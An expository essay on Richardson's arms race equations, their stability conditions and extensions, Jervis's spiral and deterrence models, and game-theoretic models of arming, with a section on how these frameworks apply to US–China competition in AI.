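# Richardson's arms race equations and spiral models, and their application to AI

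## Arms races and the two rival theories of what they do

An arms race is an enduring rivalry in which two or more hostile powers compete to acquire military capability. They may compete to have more of the same weapon, such as battleships or nuclear warheads, or to have better ones. They may also build different things. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, counts the contest between castle design and siege equipment as an arms race. The phrase dates from the nineteenth century. Many people blamed the First World War on the arming that came before it. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote afterwards that great armaments lead inevitably to war.

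Most talk of arms races rests on the idea of action and reaction, in which one side arms because the other does. British naval policy before 1914 is a fairly clear example. The government aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so foreign shipbuilding led directly to more British shipbuilding. But a race can look the same without this cause. Two hostile states may both arm quickly because each has a powerful arms industry at home, or because both fear a third country. Dieter Senghaas, a critic whom Smith cites, thought that states arm mostly for internal reasons and called the action–reaction scheme "highly dubious". According to the peace researcher Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, this dispute became heated and ideological, as did a second one over whether arms races lead to war.

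The historian Joseph Maiolo has pointed out that the sporting metaphor is misleading because arming states, unlike athletes, have no start or finish line. A state that pulls ahead in warships this year has to keep spending to stay ahead, because its rival can order more. Anyone who speaks of "winning" an arms race therefore needs to explain what the winner gets and why the loser cannot take it back.

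### Richardson, and two meanings of "stable"

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist and Quaker, turned action and reaction into mathematics. He was also a founder of numerical weather forecasting. He refused military service in the First World War and drove an ambulance in France instead. During those years he began to describe the causes of war as systems of equations, and he published the result in 1919 as *The Mathematical Psychology of War*.

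Richardson then drifted away from the subject, perhaps, as Gleditsch reports, because he hoped that the war had been too terrible for anyone to repeat. The 1930s ended that hope, and he returned to the subject, working mostly alone and for years around a teaching job in Paisley. His two large books on conflict were published only in 1960, seven years after his death. One of them, *Arms and Insecurity*, brought his arms race model to a wide readership. The timing was good for the model because many people then believed that the contest between East and West would end in nuclear war, as Gleditsch (2019) recalls in *Lewis F Richardson*.

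Richardson's model has two equations, one for each side. In each, a state arms faster the more arms its rival has and more slowly the more it has itself, with a constant added for grievances. The model leaves out deliberation, and Richardson said that it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". It also leaves out the decision to go to war, so readers need to be careful with one of its central words.

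In the equations, a race is stable when both sides' arms settle at an equilibrium, where neither side adds or cuts. It is unstable when arms move away from that point, for instance by growing ever faster. Smith separates this from strategic stability, a looser term that usually means, roughly, that neither side has much reason to start a war. A race can have one kind of stability without the other. Suppose two states hold their missile forces constant for twenty years, but each could destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack. Their race is stable in Richardson's sense, but a crisis between them would still be extremely dangerous, because whoever fired first would gain so much. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, European leaders in 1914 believed that striking first would bring a large advantage, and this belief made the war hard to avoid once the crisis was severe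 (Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*). Richardson suggested that an unstable race, with runaway growth in arms, could lead to war, but Smith notes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

### Two accounts of what arming does to a rival

The equations describe only how arms grow, so a separate theory has to connect arms with war. The best-known attempt to sort out the possibilities is Jervis (1976), *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, which compares two accounts. In both, leaders bring on a war by misjudging how a rival will respond. In the spiral model, they threaten a state they should have reassured; in the deterrence model, they make concessions to a state they should have resisted.

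The spiral model grows out of the security dilemma, which John Herz and Herbert Butterfield described around 1950. No authority enforces agreements between states, so each must protect itself, and many of the steps it takes make others less secure. Householders rarely face this problem, because window bars alarm only burglars, as Jervis (1978) remarks in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. But Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet big enough to do that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful navy, Grey argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He had a point, but German officials could see that the Royal Navy could threaten their trade and colonies in any quarrel.

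The spiral begins when one state arms out of fear. Its rival, which also wants only to be safe, sees forces that could attack it and arms in reply. The leaders of the first state know that they mean no harm and assume that the rival knows it too, so they see hostility as the only explanation for its arming. They conclude that they have been too mild, and arm again. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, reasoned this way in 1950 as United States troops advanced through Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. He saw no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility.

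A 2018 lecture note on MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fed by misperception, such as Acheson's, and classes spirals that come from security competition separately. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, challenges two parts of Jervis's argument. Jervis had explained that a state's buildup fails because the threatened rival arms too and cancels the gain. Glaser objects that this shows only why the state ends up less safe than it was just after its buildup, not why it ends up less safe than before anyone began. Jervis had also said that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival's forces are for. Glaser considers assuming the worst a flaw in reasoning, because a buildup that carries no information about motives should leave the rival's estimate of them unchanged.

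Glaser takes a better answer from Andrew Kydd's work in game theory. If a rival thinks the other state might already feel secure, then further arming by that state is evidence that it wants to expand, and a rational rival should become more worried. Two states that want only safety can therefore frighten each other even if both reason correctly.

The deterrence model begins with a different rival, one that wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists what the model takes for granted. The rival is highly expansionist and shares few interests with the defender. It understands perfectly well that the defender is no threat to it. It reads concessions as weakness, and it treats the defender's conduct on one issue as a guide to its conduct on every other. Against such a state a buildup works, because it raises the price of attack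 for leaders who were never afraid in the first place. A concession does the damage. The rival concludes that its threats succeeded and makes more of them, and when the defender finally does stand firm the rival does not believe it, goes a step too far and starts a war that it could have avoided. (Glaser adds that readers often mistake this model for deterrence theory in general, which makes none of these assumptions.)

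### The rival's aims

The two models hardly compete as theories. Jervis argues that people who disagree over them mostly disagree about what a particular state wants. During the Cold War, people who thought the Soviet Union was frightened tended to favour conciliation, while those who thought it was predatory tended to favour arming against it, but the two groups could agree on nearly everything else about international politics.

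Scholars usually distinguish status quo states, which are content with the existing order or at least unwilling to sacrifice much to change it, from revisionist states, which want to overturn it. The distinction is rough because, as Jervis (2001) observes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, few states are wholly satisfied and almost all will improve their position when doing so requires little sacrifice. Aggressive states stand out by how much they will risk, as Nazi Germany did when it staked its own survival on a chance to remake the world.

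Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a state's motives are defensive or offensive, and sometimes so do historians with access to the archives. Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 looks defensive if the aim was to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union. Later research indicates that he also wanted leverage over West Berlin, which makes the move look offensive. But according to Jervis, Berlin mattered so much to Khrushchev for defensive reasons, because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and to prop up East Germany.

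Some cases also fit neither model. Glaser argues that both leave out states that are greedy and also insecure. Threats may deter such a state from expanding but also make it more insecure. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma in which both sides would be satisfied with security but cannot get it, perhaps because each feels safe only with the larger army. Reassurance fails in this case even though neither side wants to expand.

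A government that misjudges whether its rival is aggressive or afraid will do itself serious harm either way, because the policy that suits one kind of rival is harmful with the other. Jervis quotes an argument from Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, that a country unsure of Soviet intentions should build up its arms, because it would need them if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not. According to the spiral model, if the Soviets were merely afraid, the buildup would also frighten them more and lead them to arm further.

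Conciliation also has risks. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a teaching note on Jervis's chapter, lists four conditions under which concessions are most dangerous: the rival is an aggressor and knows it, its demands are illegitimate and it knows that too, it is strong enough to think its threats won the concession, and the concession increases its power to take more. But an aggressor that sincerely believes it is the injured party, as the note suggests Germany did under Kaiser Wilhelm II, may see firmness as a further injury, so appeasement may be safer.

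Jervis advised choosing policies that would not fail disastrously if the guess about an adversary's intentions turned out wrong. That means combining threats and a visible willingness to fight with promises and real attention to the adversary's interests. He admitted that neither politicians nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

Neither model has a clear-cut historical example. Jervis doubts even the standard cases, which are the Second World War for the deterrence model and the First World War for the spiral model. Hitler preferred war to the concessions that peace required, so he would have gone to war even if he had seen British and French resolve more clearly. The governments of 1914 may have judged one another's intentions fairly well.

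A visible spiral of hostility also doesn't show that the spiral model is right. Tension between the United States and Japan rose in an apparent spiral through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. But Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that, so in Jervis's view the escalation mostly revealed a conflict that was already there. This makes it hard to tell the models apart by watching two states arm.

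### Why people apply these ideas to AI

Many politicians, executives and commentators now call the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence an arms race. They do so because both governments expect AI to add to military and economic power, and people in both countries can argue that slowing down would give the other country the advantage. Those who want to go faster usually use the logic of the deterrence model, and those who want restraint usually warn of a spiral.

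To apply Richardson's equations to AI, we have to specify what their two quantities measure. Richardson never quite did this for arms. Smith regards this vagueness as a strength, because it lets the model fit so many settings, and a weakness, because it makes the model so hard to refute. In AI, the candidates include money, the capability of the best systems, and compute, which is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. These can move differently, since two countries may get very different results from the same spending.

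Applying the equations also requires knowing who is reacting to whom. Private companies build much of the AI in both China and the United States, and a company may be reacting to a domestic competitor rather than to the other country. The equations apply to the two states only if one side's effort would have been smaller had the other's been smaller, and only if that response stays fairly steady over the period being modeled.

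Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that the Richardson approach assumes constant or declining returns, so that each addition to a large arsenal adds no more strength than the last. Where returns increase, the leader's dominance can reinforce itself, and the same two rivals might settle at either a high or a low level of arms. Some people expect AI to have increasing returns, to the point where an early lead becomes permanent. In effect, they expect a race that one side can win for good, a possibility that Richardson's equations do not include.

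The spiral and deterrence models apply to AI only if one side's progress makes the other less secure or restrains it, and if leaders respond to what they believe about each other's aims. If companies would build the same systems at the same speed without a foreign rival, neither reassurance nor firmness between governments would change much.

People have applied the arms race metaphor to a new field before. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote about arms races between predators and prey, and they specified who was racing and over what period. A fox chasing a rabbit is in a race that lasts seconds, while the arms race is between the two lineages, as foxes evolve to catch rabbits and rabbits evolve to escape. The same distinctions matter for AI. A company that hurries out a model weeks after a competitor's release and a state that spends a decade building a chip industry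 are in different races, and evidence about one may be of little use for understanding the other.

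## Richardson's equations and when they are stable

Richardson's model follows the arms of two rival states through time. Let x stand for the arms of one state, y for the arms of the other, and t for time in years. Each state's arms then change at the rate

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

A positive rate means that a state is arming, and a negative rate means that it is cutting.

The term ky is the state's reaction to its rival. If k is 0.2 per year and the rival has 100 units of arms, the state adds 20 units a year in response. Richardson called k and l "defence coefficients" because he took fear to be the motive. The term −αx is fatigue, the restraining effect of the expense of the arms a state already has. If α is 0.4 per year and the state has 100 units, fatigue subtracts 40 units a year. The coefficients k, l, α and β are all positive.

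The grievance terms g and h can be positive or negative. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, described them as feelings about the treaty situation rather than about arms. A state that resents a lost province has a positive g even if its neighbour has no army, while a contented state has a negative g. No country's name appears in the equations because Richardson supposed that the motives were common to mankind and only the numbers differed between nations.

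Smith points out that the fatigue coefficient α could also measure bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a state moves towards the level of arms it wants. On that last reading, the wanted level is (ky + g)/α, and the state closes a fraction α of the remaining gap each year. The policy lesson depends on what α measures. A larger α restrains the race if it measures fatigue, but if it measures speed, a state that buys weapons faster also responds faster to its rival, so α and k rise together and the race is no more restrained than before.

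### Where the race would rest

At an equilibrium neither side adds or cuts, so both rates are zero. The first equation then gives αx = ky + g and the second gives βy = lx + h. Substituting y = (lx + h)/β into the first and collecting the terms in x gives (αβ − kl)x = βg + kh. The equilibrium is therefore

x0 = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl)

y0 = (lg + αh)/(αβ − kl)

There is exactly one such point unless αβ equals kl.

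Whether arms move towards this point depends on how strongly a disturbance comes back to the state that caused it. Suppose the first state acquires one extra unit and keeps it. The second state's resting level rises by l/β. That rise in turn lifts the first state's own resting level by k/α times as much, so one round of reaction turns one unit into kl/(αβ) units. If this fraction is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out. If it is above one, each round is bigger. The race is stable when

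αβ > kl

The race is stable when the product of the two fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the two reaction coefficients. Because only the products matter, a state that reacts weakly to its rival can offset one that reacts strongly. With α = β = 0.4, the race is still stable if one state has a reaction coefficient of 1.0 and the other has 0.1.

The formal proof measures each side's distance from equilibrium, X = x − x0 and Y = y − y0, which removes the grievances from the equations. It then looks for solutions in which both distances change in proportion to e^(λt), where a negative λ means that they shrink and a positive λ that they grow. As the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show, λ must satisfy

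λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0

and the two roots are λ = ½[−(α + β) ± √((α − β)² + 4kl)]. The quantity under the square root is always positive, so both roots are real numbers, and two states that obey these equations never swing back and forth in cycles. Both roots are negative exactly when αβ exceeds kl.

When kl is larger, one root is positive and the other negative. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, identify this as a saddle point. Arms levels that start on one particular line approach the point, and those that start anywhere else eventually diverge from it.

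### Two worked examples

Two identical states with α = β = 0.4 and g = h = 10 would each settle at g/α = 25 units if they had no rival to react to.

If each side now reacts to the other with k = l = 0.2, then αβ is 0.16 and kl is 0.04, so the race is stable. The equilibrium is (4 + 2)/0.12 = 50 for both sides, twice what each would hold alone. The roots are −0.2, which sets how fast the total of the two arsenals settles, and −0.6, which sets how fast the gap between them closes. The gap closes faster, so two states that start out unequal will become nearly equal well before they reach 50.

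If both reaction coefficients rise to 0.5, kl is 0.25, which exceeds 0.16, and the equilibrium is (4 + 5)/(−0.09) = −100. The roots are +0.1 and −0.9. If both states start with nothing, each one's arms follow 100(e^(0.1t) − 1), which reaches about 101 after seven years and keeps growing. The gap between unequal rivals still closes, and faster than before, so parity does not show that a race is stabilizing. If one state starts at zero and the other at 40, after three years they are less than three units apart, but both are above 60 and climbing.

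A third pair of states, with reaction coefficients of 0.39, narrowly meets the stability condition. The table gives each state's arms when both begin at zero.

| Reaction coefficients | Equilibrium | After 1 year | After 7 years | After 14 years | After 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 9 | 38 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.39 | 1,000 | 10 | 68 | 131 | 244 |
| 0.5 | −100 | 11 | 101 | 306 | 1,544 |

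In the first year the three races are almost impossible to tell apart, because arsenals are small and nearly all the growth comes from grievances. The middle race is stable, but it settles at 1,000 and takes almost seventy years to get halfway there. A race can therefore be stable in Richardson's sense and still grow for decades and end at a high level of arms.

If reaction exactly balances fatigue, with all four coefficients at 0.4, there is no equilibrium and each side adds 10 units a year forever.

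### Grievance, goodwill and disarmament

In both main examples, the two states had grievances. When grievances are positive, a stable race settles at a positive level of arms. An unstable race grows from any starting point above zero, because its equilibrium would require negative levels of arms, which are impossible.

Goodwill on both sides reverses these positions. In a stable race the equilibrium is then negative, so arms fall to zero and stay there. If only one state is contented, it may still have to arm. With the stable coefficients above and grievance terms g = 10 and h = −4, the aggrieved state settles at about 27 units and the contented one at about 3. The contented state would hold no arms if its neighbour were unarmed.

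The strangest case is an unstable race between two contented states. If the reaction coefficients stay at 0.5 and both grievances change to −10, the equilibrium moves to +100 and becomes a threshold between decline and growth. If both states begin at 90, their arms shrink, slowly at first, and reach zero after about 23 years. If both begin at 110, their arms grow without limit, though neither has any quarrel with the other. Only the starting level of arms differs between the two cases.

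This case is the closest the equations come to the spiral model. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson spoke of a "tragic moral dilemma" here and thought that much of what people blame as aggressive intention (g or h) was only defensiveness (k or l). A foreign observer has trouble telling the two apart. For example, a state that faces 100 units of enemy arms and adds 20 a year, before fatigue, may have a reaction coefficient of 0.2 and no grievance, or a grievance of 20 and no fear. The observer could distinguish these only by seeing how the state responds when its rival cuts its arms.

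Richardson also applied the equations to disarmament. If both arsenals and both grievances are zero at the same moment, the arsenals stay at zero, a condition he called "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction". Disarmament without satisfaction does not last. If a treaty abolishes all arms at once but leaves the grievances, then dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, both positive, and the states immediately begin to rearm. In the stable example, each would be back to about 32 units within five years and 43 within ten. Disarmament by one side alone does not last either, because the other side's arms give the disarmed state a reason to rearm even if it has no grievance.

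Even the permanent peace is unstable if the reaction coefficients are too high. With k = l = 0.5 and no grievances, two unarmed states remain unarmed, but if each acquires a single unit, both arsenals then grow by about 10 per cent a year. A treaty that settled every grievance would not prevent this. The states would have to fear each other's arms less, or be more restrained by the cost of their own.

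### Negative arms and limits to growth

An equilibrium of −100 seems meaningless if x counts battleships, so Richardson redefined x as threats minus cooperation. He measured threats by a state's defence budget and cooperation by its exports to the other side, both in pounds sterling, so x is negative whenever a state sells its rival more than it spends on arms. He used this version to fit the European figures for 1909 to 1913. Under this definition, two states that drop below the watershed continue past disarmament to ever closer cooperation.

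Endless growth on the uphill side is no more realistic. Beckmann and colleagues suggest reading it as a sign that the conflict will cross a threshold and change its nature, for instance by becoming open fighting. They also try replacing the reaction with a probability. In each of many small encounters, a state either escalates or backs down, and it is more likely to escalate against a more aggressive opponent. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the reaction levels off, and the race has a stable resting point however alarmed the two sides become. The runaway solution therefore depends on assuming that, at every level, a state facing twice the arms reacts twice as hard. That is plausible for modest changes, but much less so for a state already spending most of what it can raise.

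### States that react to the gap

A state may care less about how much its rival has than about how far behind it is. Richardson wrote this version as

dx/dt = K(y − x) − αx + g

dy/dt = L(x − y) − βy + h

and regarded it as a model of rivalry, while the original was a model of fear. Collecting terms shows that it has the same form as before, with K and L as the reaction coefficients and α + K and β + L as the fatigue coefficients. The stability condition becomes (α + K)(β + L) > KL. Multiplied out, this is αβ + αL + βK > 0, which is true for any positive numbers. A race of this kind is always stable.

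This is because rivalry stops driving a state to arm once it has caught up. Two identical states with α = 0.4 and g = 10 settle at 25 units each, the same amount each would hold without a rival, even if K and L are very large. Richardson concluded that the equations were "not an adequate description of the interaction between nations", because arms races do occur, but he had no doubt that rivalry had some effect.

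His objection is strongest when states want only to match each other. If each instead wants twice what the other has, K(y − x) becomes K(2y − x), and the rival's term changes in the same way. With K = L = 0.5 and α = β = 0.4, the reaction coefficients are 1.0 and the effective fatigue coefficients are 0.9, so the race is unstable, with a positive root of 0.1. Britain's naval target before 1914 was roughly like this. A race can be stable if one state has such a goal and its rival accepts being smaller, but two states cannot both achieve it against each other.

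Beckmann and colleagues examine another change, in which a state responds to its rival's latest increase rather than to the size of its rival's arsenal. Without such increases, each side drifts back to its normal level. The outcome then depends on the size of the responses and no longer on the speed of the drift. If each side answers an increase of one unit with an increase of less than one, both return to normal. A restrained state can again compensate for an aggressive one. Beckmann and colleagues find this condition more plausible than the original. It is also easier to turn into advice, since a government can choose to answer each increase with a smaller one.

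### Three states, each pair of them stable

Richardson extended his equations to any number of countries by giving each country a separate reaction coefficient for every other country. In September 1938 he drew up a table of these coefficients for ten countries, based on years of following the newspapers and the radio. He apologised that the table was partly a work of art, or perhaps of caricature.

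Smith notes that three nations can form an unstable group even when every pair among them is stable. For example, suppose three identical states have α = 0.4 and every k = 0.25. Any two of them alone are stable because 0.4² = 0.16 exceeds 0.25² = 0.0625. The pair's roots are −0.15 and −0.65, and with grievances of 10 the two states settle at about 67 units each.

Bring in the third state. Each country now reacts to two others, and if all three have the same arms x,

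dx/dt = 0.25x + 0.25x − 0.4x + g = 0.1x + g

The root is +0.1. With grievances of 10, arms starting from zero follow 100(e^(0.1t) − 1), as in the unstable pair, where reactions were much stronger. Differences between the three states still shrink, with a root of −0.65, so their arms converge on a common level that grows without limit.

A system of identical states is stable only if the fatigue coefficient α exceeds the reaction coefficient k times the number of rivals each state faces. With three states, k must be below half of α. Beckmann and colleagues misstate this condition and require only that α exceed k, which is enough only for two states. Their example of a stable trio, with α = 0.1 and k = 0.05, lies exactly on the border between stability and instability. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of states grows. Ten identical states with α = 0.4 are stable only if k is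 below about 0.044, a reaction that would hardly be noticeable between two states.

A third party can also calm an arms race. Richardson kept all the reaction coefficients positive, but Beckmann and colleagues allow for a peacekeeper whose involvement grows as the other two arm and in turn reduces their arming. In their example, the two rivals would be in a runaway arms race if left alone. With the peacekeeper present, all three levels rise and fall in a repeating cycle, because the peacekeeper steps in when tension is high and withdraws when it drops. Two states following Richardson's original equations cannot cycle like this. The regular cycle depends on the exact numbers in the example, and slightly more fatigue would make the swings die away.

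### Slow reactions

In the original equations each state responds instantly. Real governments need time to learn what a rival is building, to vote the money and to build something in reply. An early attempt to include this was Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*. A paper of May 2026 by two mathematicians corrects the result. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study the equations

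dx/dt = k·y(t − τ) − α·x(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = l·x(t − τ) − β·y(t − τ) + h

where τ is the delay and y(t − τ) means the rival's arms as they were τ years ago. They take a race that would be stable without delay, so αβ exceeds kl, and prove that it remains stable if and only if τ is less than

π[(α + β) − √((α + β)² − 4(αβ − kl))] / [4(αβ − kl)]

This threshold is one third of Hill's. It also equals π/2 divided by the absolute value of the faster root of the original equations. In the stable example that root is −0.6, so the system stays stable for delays of up to about 2.6 years, whereas Hill's condition would have allowed nearly eight.

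The faster root governs the gap between identical states, so the gap becomes unstable first. One state gets ahead, the other responds to old information and overshoots, and the lead passes back and forth. At the threshold, a full swing takes four times the delay, or about ten and a half years in the example. Stronger fatigue lowers the threshold, because states that correct more sharply on old information overshoot by more. Doubling α and β to 0.8 cuts the threshold to about 1.6 years. Faria and Martynyuk prove that stability does not return at longer delays.

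In these linear equations, the swings grow without limit once the delay passes the threshold. Faria and Martynyuk therefore add hostility that varies nonlinearly with the level of arms, and show that regular cycles appear near the threshold. The cycles are stable if hostility levels off as arsenals become very large, and they describe this case as a chronic arms race with lulls and surges. If hostility grows faster and faster, the cycles are unstable and a disturbance can send arms out of control.

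Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides want it, is too strong. Their equations assume that a state responds as slowly to its own arms as to its rival's, but a government usually knows what it is spending this year. If fatigue acts at once and only the reaction to the rival is delayed, a race with αβ greater than kl is stable however long the delay. This is because delay doesn't strengthen the reaction, and immediate fatigue is already strong enough to contain it. The danger they describe applies to states that cannot quickly cut their own programmes, for example because they are bound by orders placed years ago.

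### What the equations leave out

Richardson knew how much he was simplifying. He said the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think, which was partly a warning, since people who did stop to think could change the coefficients. He defended the method by arguing that large groups behave more regularly than individuals, and in 1951 he called it instructive as long as readers remembered that it was a caricature. By then he counted only three great arms races, two of which had ended in war and one of which was still going on. Three were too few for statistics, so he analyzed motives instead.

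One of those motives was submission. States acquire arms in peacetime partly to overawe their enemies, and if this works, the enemy arms less. The basic equations cannot represent this because k and l are always positive, so more arms on one side always produce more on the other. Richardson added "submissiveness" terms in 1939 to allow for the opposite effect. Without them, the equations rule out the deterrence model's main claim by assumption.

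The same equations can also describe people who do think. Smith reports that in 1975 Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the strategies of states trying to do as well as possible in a nuclear war. So a good fit between the equations and a country's behaviour would not show that its leaders were acting mechanically.

Scott Gates, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Anja Shortland, whom Smith quotes, objected in 2016 that the model contains no decision to use force. Predicting war with it therefore requires an added rule for when war begins. If war begins when each side has 300 units, the unstable pair in the table goes to war after about 14 years. The pair with reaction coefficients of 0.39 also goes to war, after about 36 years, even though its race is stable by Richardson's definition.

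## Arming as a game: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and deadlock

In Richardson's equations, states react to each other's arms without making decisions. Game theory let researchers model those decisions, and after the Second World War, as the political scientist Fearon recounts, they commonly treated the arms problem as a prisoner's dilemma. But two rivals might instead be in a stag hunt or deadlock, and a policy that ends an arms race in one game can fail in another.

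In the simplest version, two states choose at the same time whether to arm or refrain. The table ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each pair is the first state's ranking, and the second is its rival's.

| First state | Rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Refrains | Arms | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
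| Arms | Refrains | 4, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Arms | Arms | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither state would want to change on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whether its rival refrains (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or arms (2 rather than 1). The equilibrium is therefore for both to arm, and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both refrained.

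In the stag hunt, a state does better by arming only if its rival arms. The game has two equilibria, one in which both states arm and one in which both refrain, and both states prefer the second. Jervis took the game from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they stay together to trap a stag, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, arming is better whatever the rival does, but both states also prefer the race to mutual restraint. So neither would want a treaty even if it were certain that the other would comply.

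Both states arming is an equilibrium in all three games, so an observer can't tell which game two states are in just from seeing them both arm.

The payoffs in Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) help explain where these rankings come from. Let c be the cost of arming, μ the value of being ahead and d the loss from being behind. A state gets 0 if both refrain, −c if both arm, μ − c if it arms alone and −d if only its rival arms. If c is more than μ but less than d, arming is worth the cost to avoid falling behind but not to get ahead, and the game is a stag hunt. If c is positive but smaller than both μ and d, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

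Deadlock requires c to be negative, which means the government gains from arming even if it gets no advantage over its rival. Baliga and Sjöström don't allow a negative c, but they do mention prestige and the support of an important constituency as private benefits of weapons, and such benefits could exceed the price of the weapons. A state with a powerful arms industry might therefore be in deadlock with a rival it hardly fears.

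### Rivals with different preferences

Two rivals may rank the outcomes differently. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, therefore analyse each state's preferences separately and then combine them. If a state with stag hunt preferences faces one with prisoner's dilemma preferences, the second will arm whatever the first does, and the first will arm in response. Reassuring the second state would not stop it from arming, because it is not arming out of fear.

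These three games do not include Chicken, in which the worst outcome for each state is that both arm. A state in Chicken would rather stay unarmed than match a rival that has already armed, so the game is a poor model of two states that both keep arming for years.

Downs and colleagues take their examples from arms races that did not end in war. Samuel Huntington had listed eight of these, including Britain and France from 1840 to 1866 and Argentina and Chile from 1890 to 1902. He dated the Anglo-German race from 1898 to 1912, so by his dates it ended two years before the First World War. Downs and colleagues compare three ways to slow such a race: acting alone, bargaining tacitly by answering restraint with restraint, and negotiating. Four kinds of uncertainty make this harder. A rival may lie about its programme, intelligence may miss it, officials may misread its purpose, and a government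 may not fully control its own side.

Even a purely defensive step has uncertain effects on a rival's arming. Suppose a state builds defences that make each enemy weapon 10 per cent less effective. The rival now needs about 10 per cent more weapons for any given objective, so each objective costs about 10 per cent more. Downs and colleagues calculate that if the rival cuts its objectives by 10 per cent, it will buy as many weapons as before. It will buy more if it cuts them by 5 per cent and fewer if it cuts them by 15 per cent.

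### How repetition can sustain restraint

If two states play a prisoner's dilemma only once, neither has a reason to keep a promise not to arm. If they play it every year, each can refrain for as long as the other does and arm permanently once it discovers cheating. A state that cheats gains μ − c a year until its rival finds out and responds, and loses c a year from then on.

Suppose each state values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, and cheating stays hidden for n years. Adding up the two streams of payoffs shows that cheating does not pay if

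δⁿ ≥ 1 − c/μ

If arming costs 4 a year and being ahead is worth 10 a year, the right-hand side is 0.6. With δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.66 when n is four and 0.59 when n is five. Restraint can therefore last if the rival discovers cheating and responds within four years, but not if the rival takes five.

This is the main case for inspections and satellites in arms control. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, likewise argues that cooperation depends partly on how well states can tell it from defection. Speed of response also determines how long one round of the game lasts. If a state can see and answer a rival's move within a week, the two are playing what Downs and colleagues call "a-game-a-week".

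The formula omits d, the loss from being behind, because it assumes that each state is sure the other is following the same rule. A state that is unsure has to consider that loss. Jervis therefore lists the loss from being exploited, along with large gains from exploiting others, among the things that make cooperation less likely.

Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, since arming every year is also an equilibrium. Under this rule, one false report of cheating would start a permanent race. Zagare finds in *Multilateral Arms Races* that adding even a third state makes restraint much harder, though a pause can still be rational for all of them, especially if some of the states could form a coalition that benefits its members.

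In a stag hunt, each state prefers not to arm if it expects its rival to refrain, so credible reassurance may be enough. In deadlock, neither reassurance nor monitoring helps. Restraint becomes possible only if something changes the payoffs, such as a budget crisis that makes arms harder to afford or a new government that gets less political benefit from them.

### A small chance of a committed armer

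If both states knew they were in a stag hunt, it would be hard to explain why they ever armed. Jervis partly blamed leaders who do not understand the spiral. Baliga and Sjöström show that rational leaders could also end up arming. In their model, each state knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's, and a few states have costs so low that they will arm whatever the rival does.

Suppose each state's cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A state loses 12 if only its rival arms and gains 0.1, before the cost of arming, if only it arms. One state in a hundred has a cost below 0.1 and is a committed armer, meaning it arms whatever its rival does. Every other state faces at least a 1 per cent chance of losing 12 if it refrains, so states with costs up to about 0.22 will arm too. This raises the chance of meeting an armed rival to 2.2 per cent, which leads states with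 costs up to 0.36 to arm. The share that arms passes 30 per cent at the tenth step and reaches 100 per cent at the seventeenth. Every state arms, although all of them, including the committed armers, would have preferred that neither side did.

Whether the process runs to the end depends on how common low costs are. If p is the chance that the rival arms, a state arms when its cost is no more than (1 − p)μ + pd. Let F(c) be the share of states whose cost is below c. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain, however small μ is, if

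F(c) × d ≥ c

for every possible cost c. They call this the multiplier condition. It fails if low costs are rare enough. For example, let F(c) be (c/10)² and raise the value of being ahead to 1, so that committed armers are still one in a hundred. The process can now stop when only 1.3 per cent of states are arming, because too few have costs just above those of the committed armers.

The unravelling also requires mutual distrust. If one state's preferences were public knowledge, restraint would again be possible. Kydd's 1997 model has only two types of state, greedy ones that want war and security seekers that want peace. Baliga and Sjöström note that in this model a security seeker has no reason to arm if the other state is very unlikely to be greedy. The unravelling requires a continuous range of types between these two.

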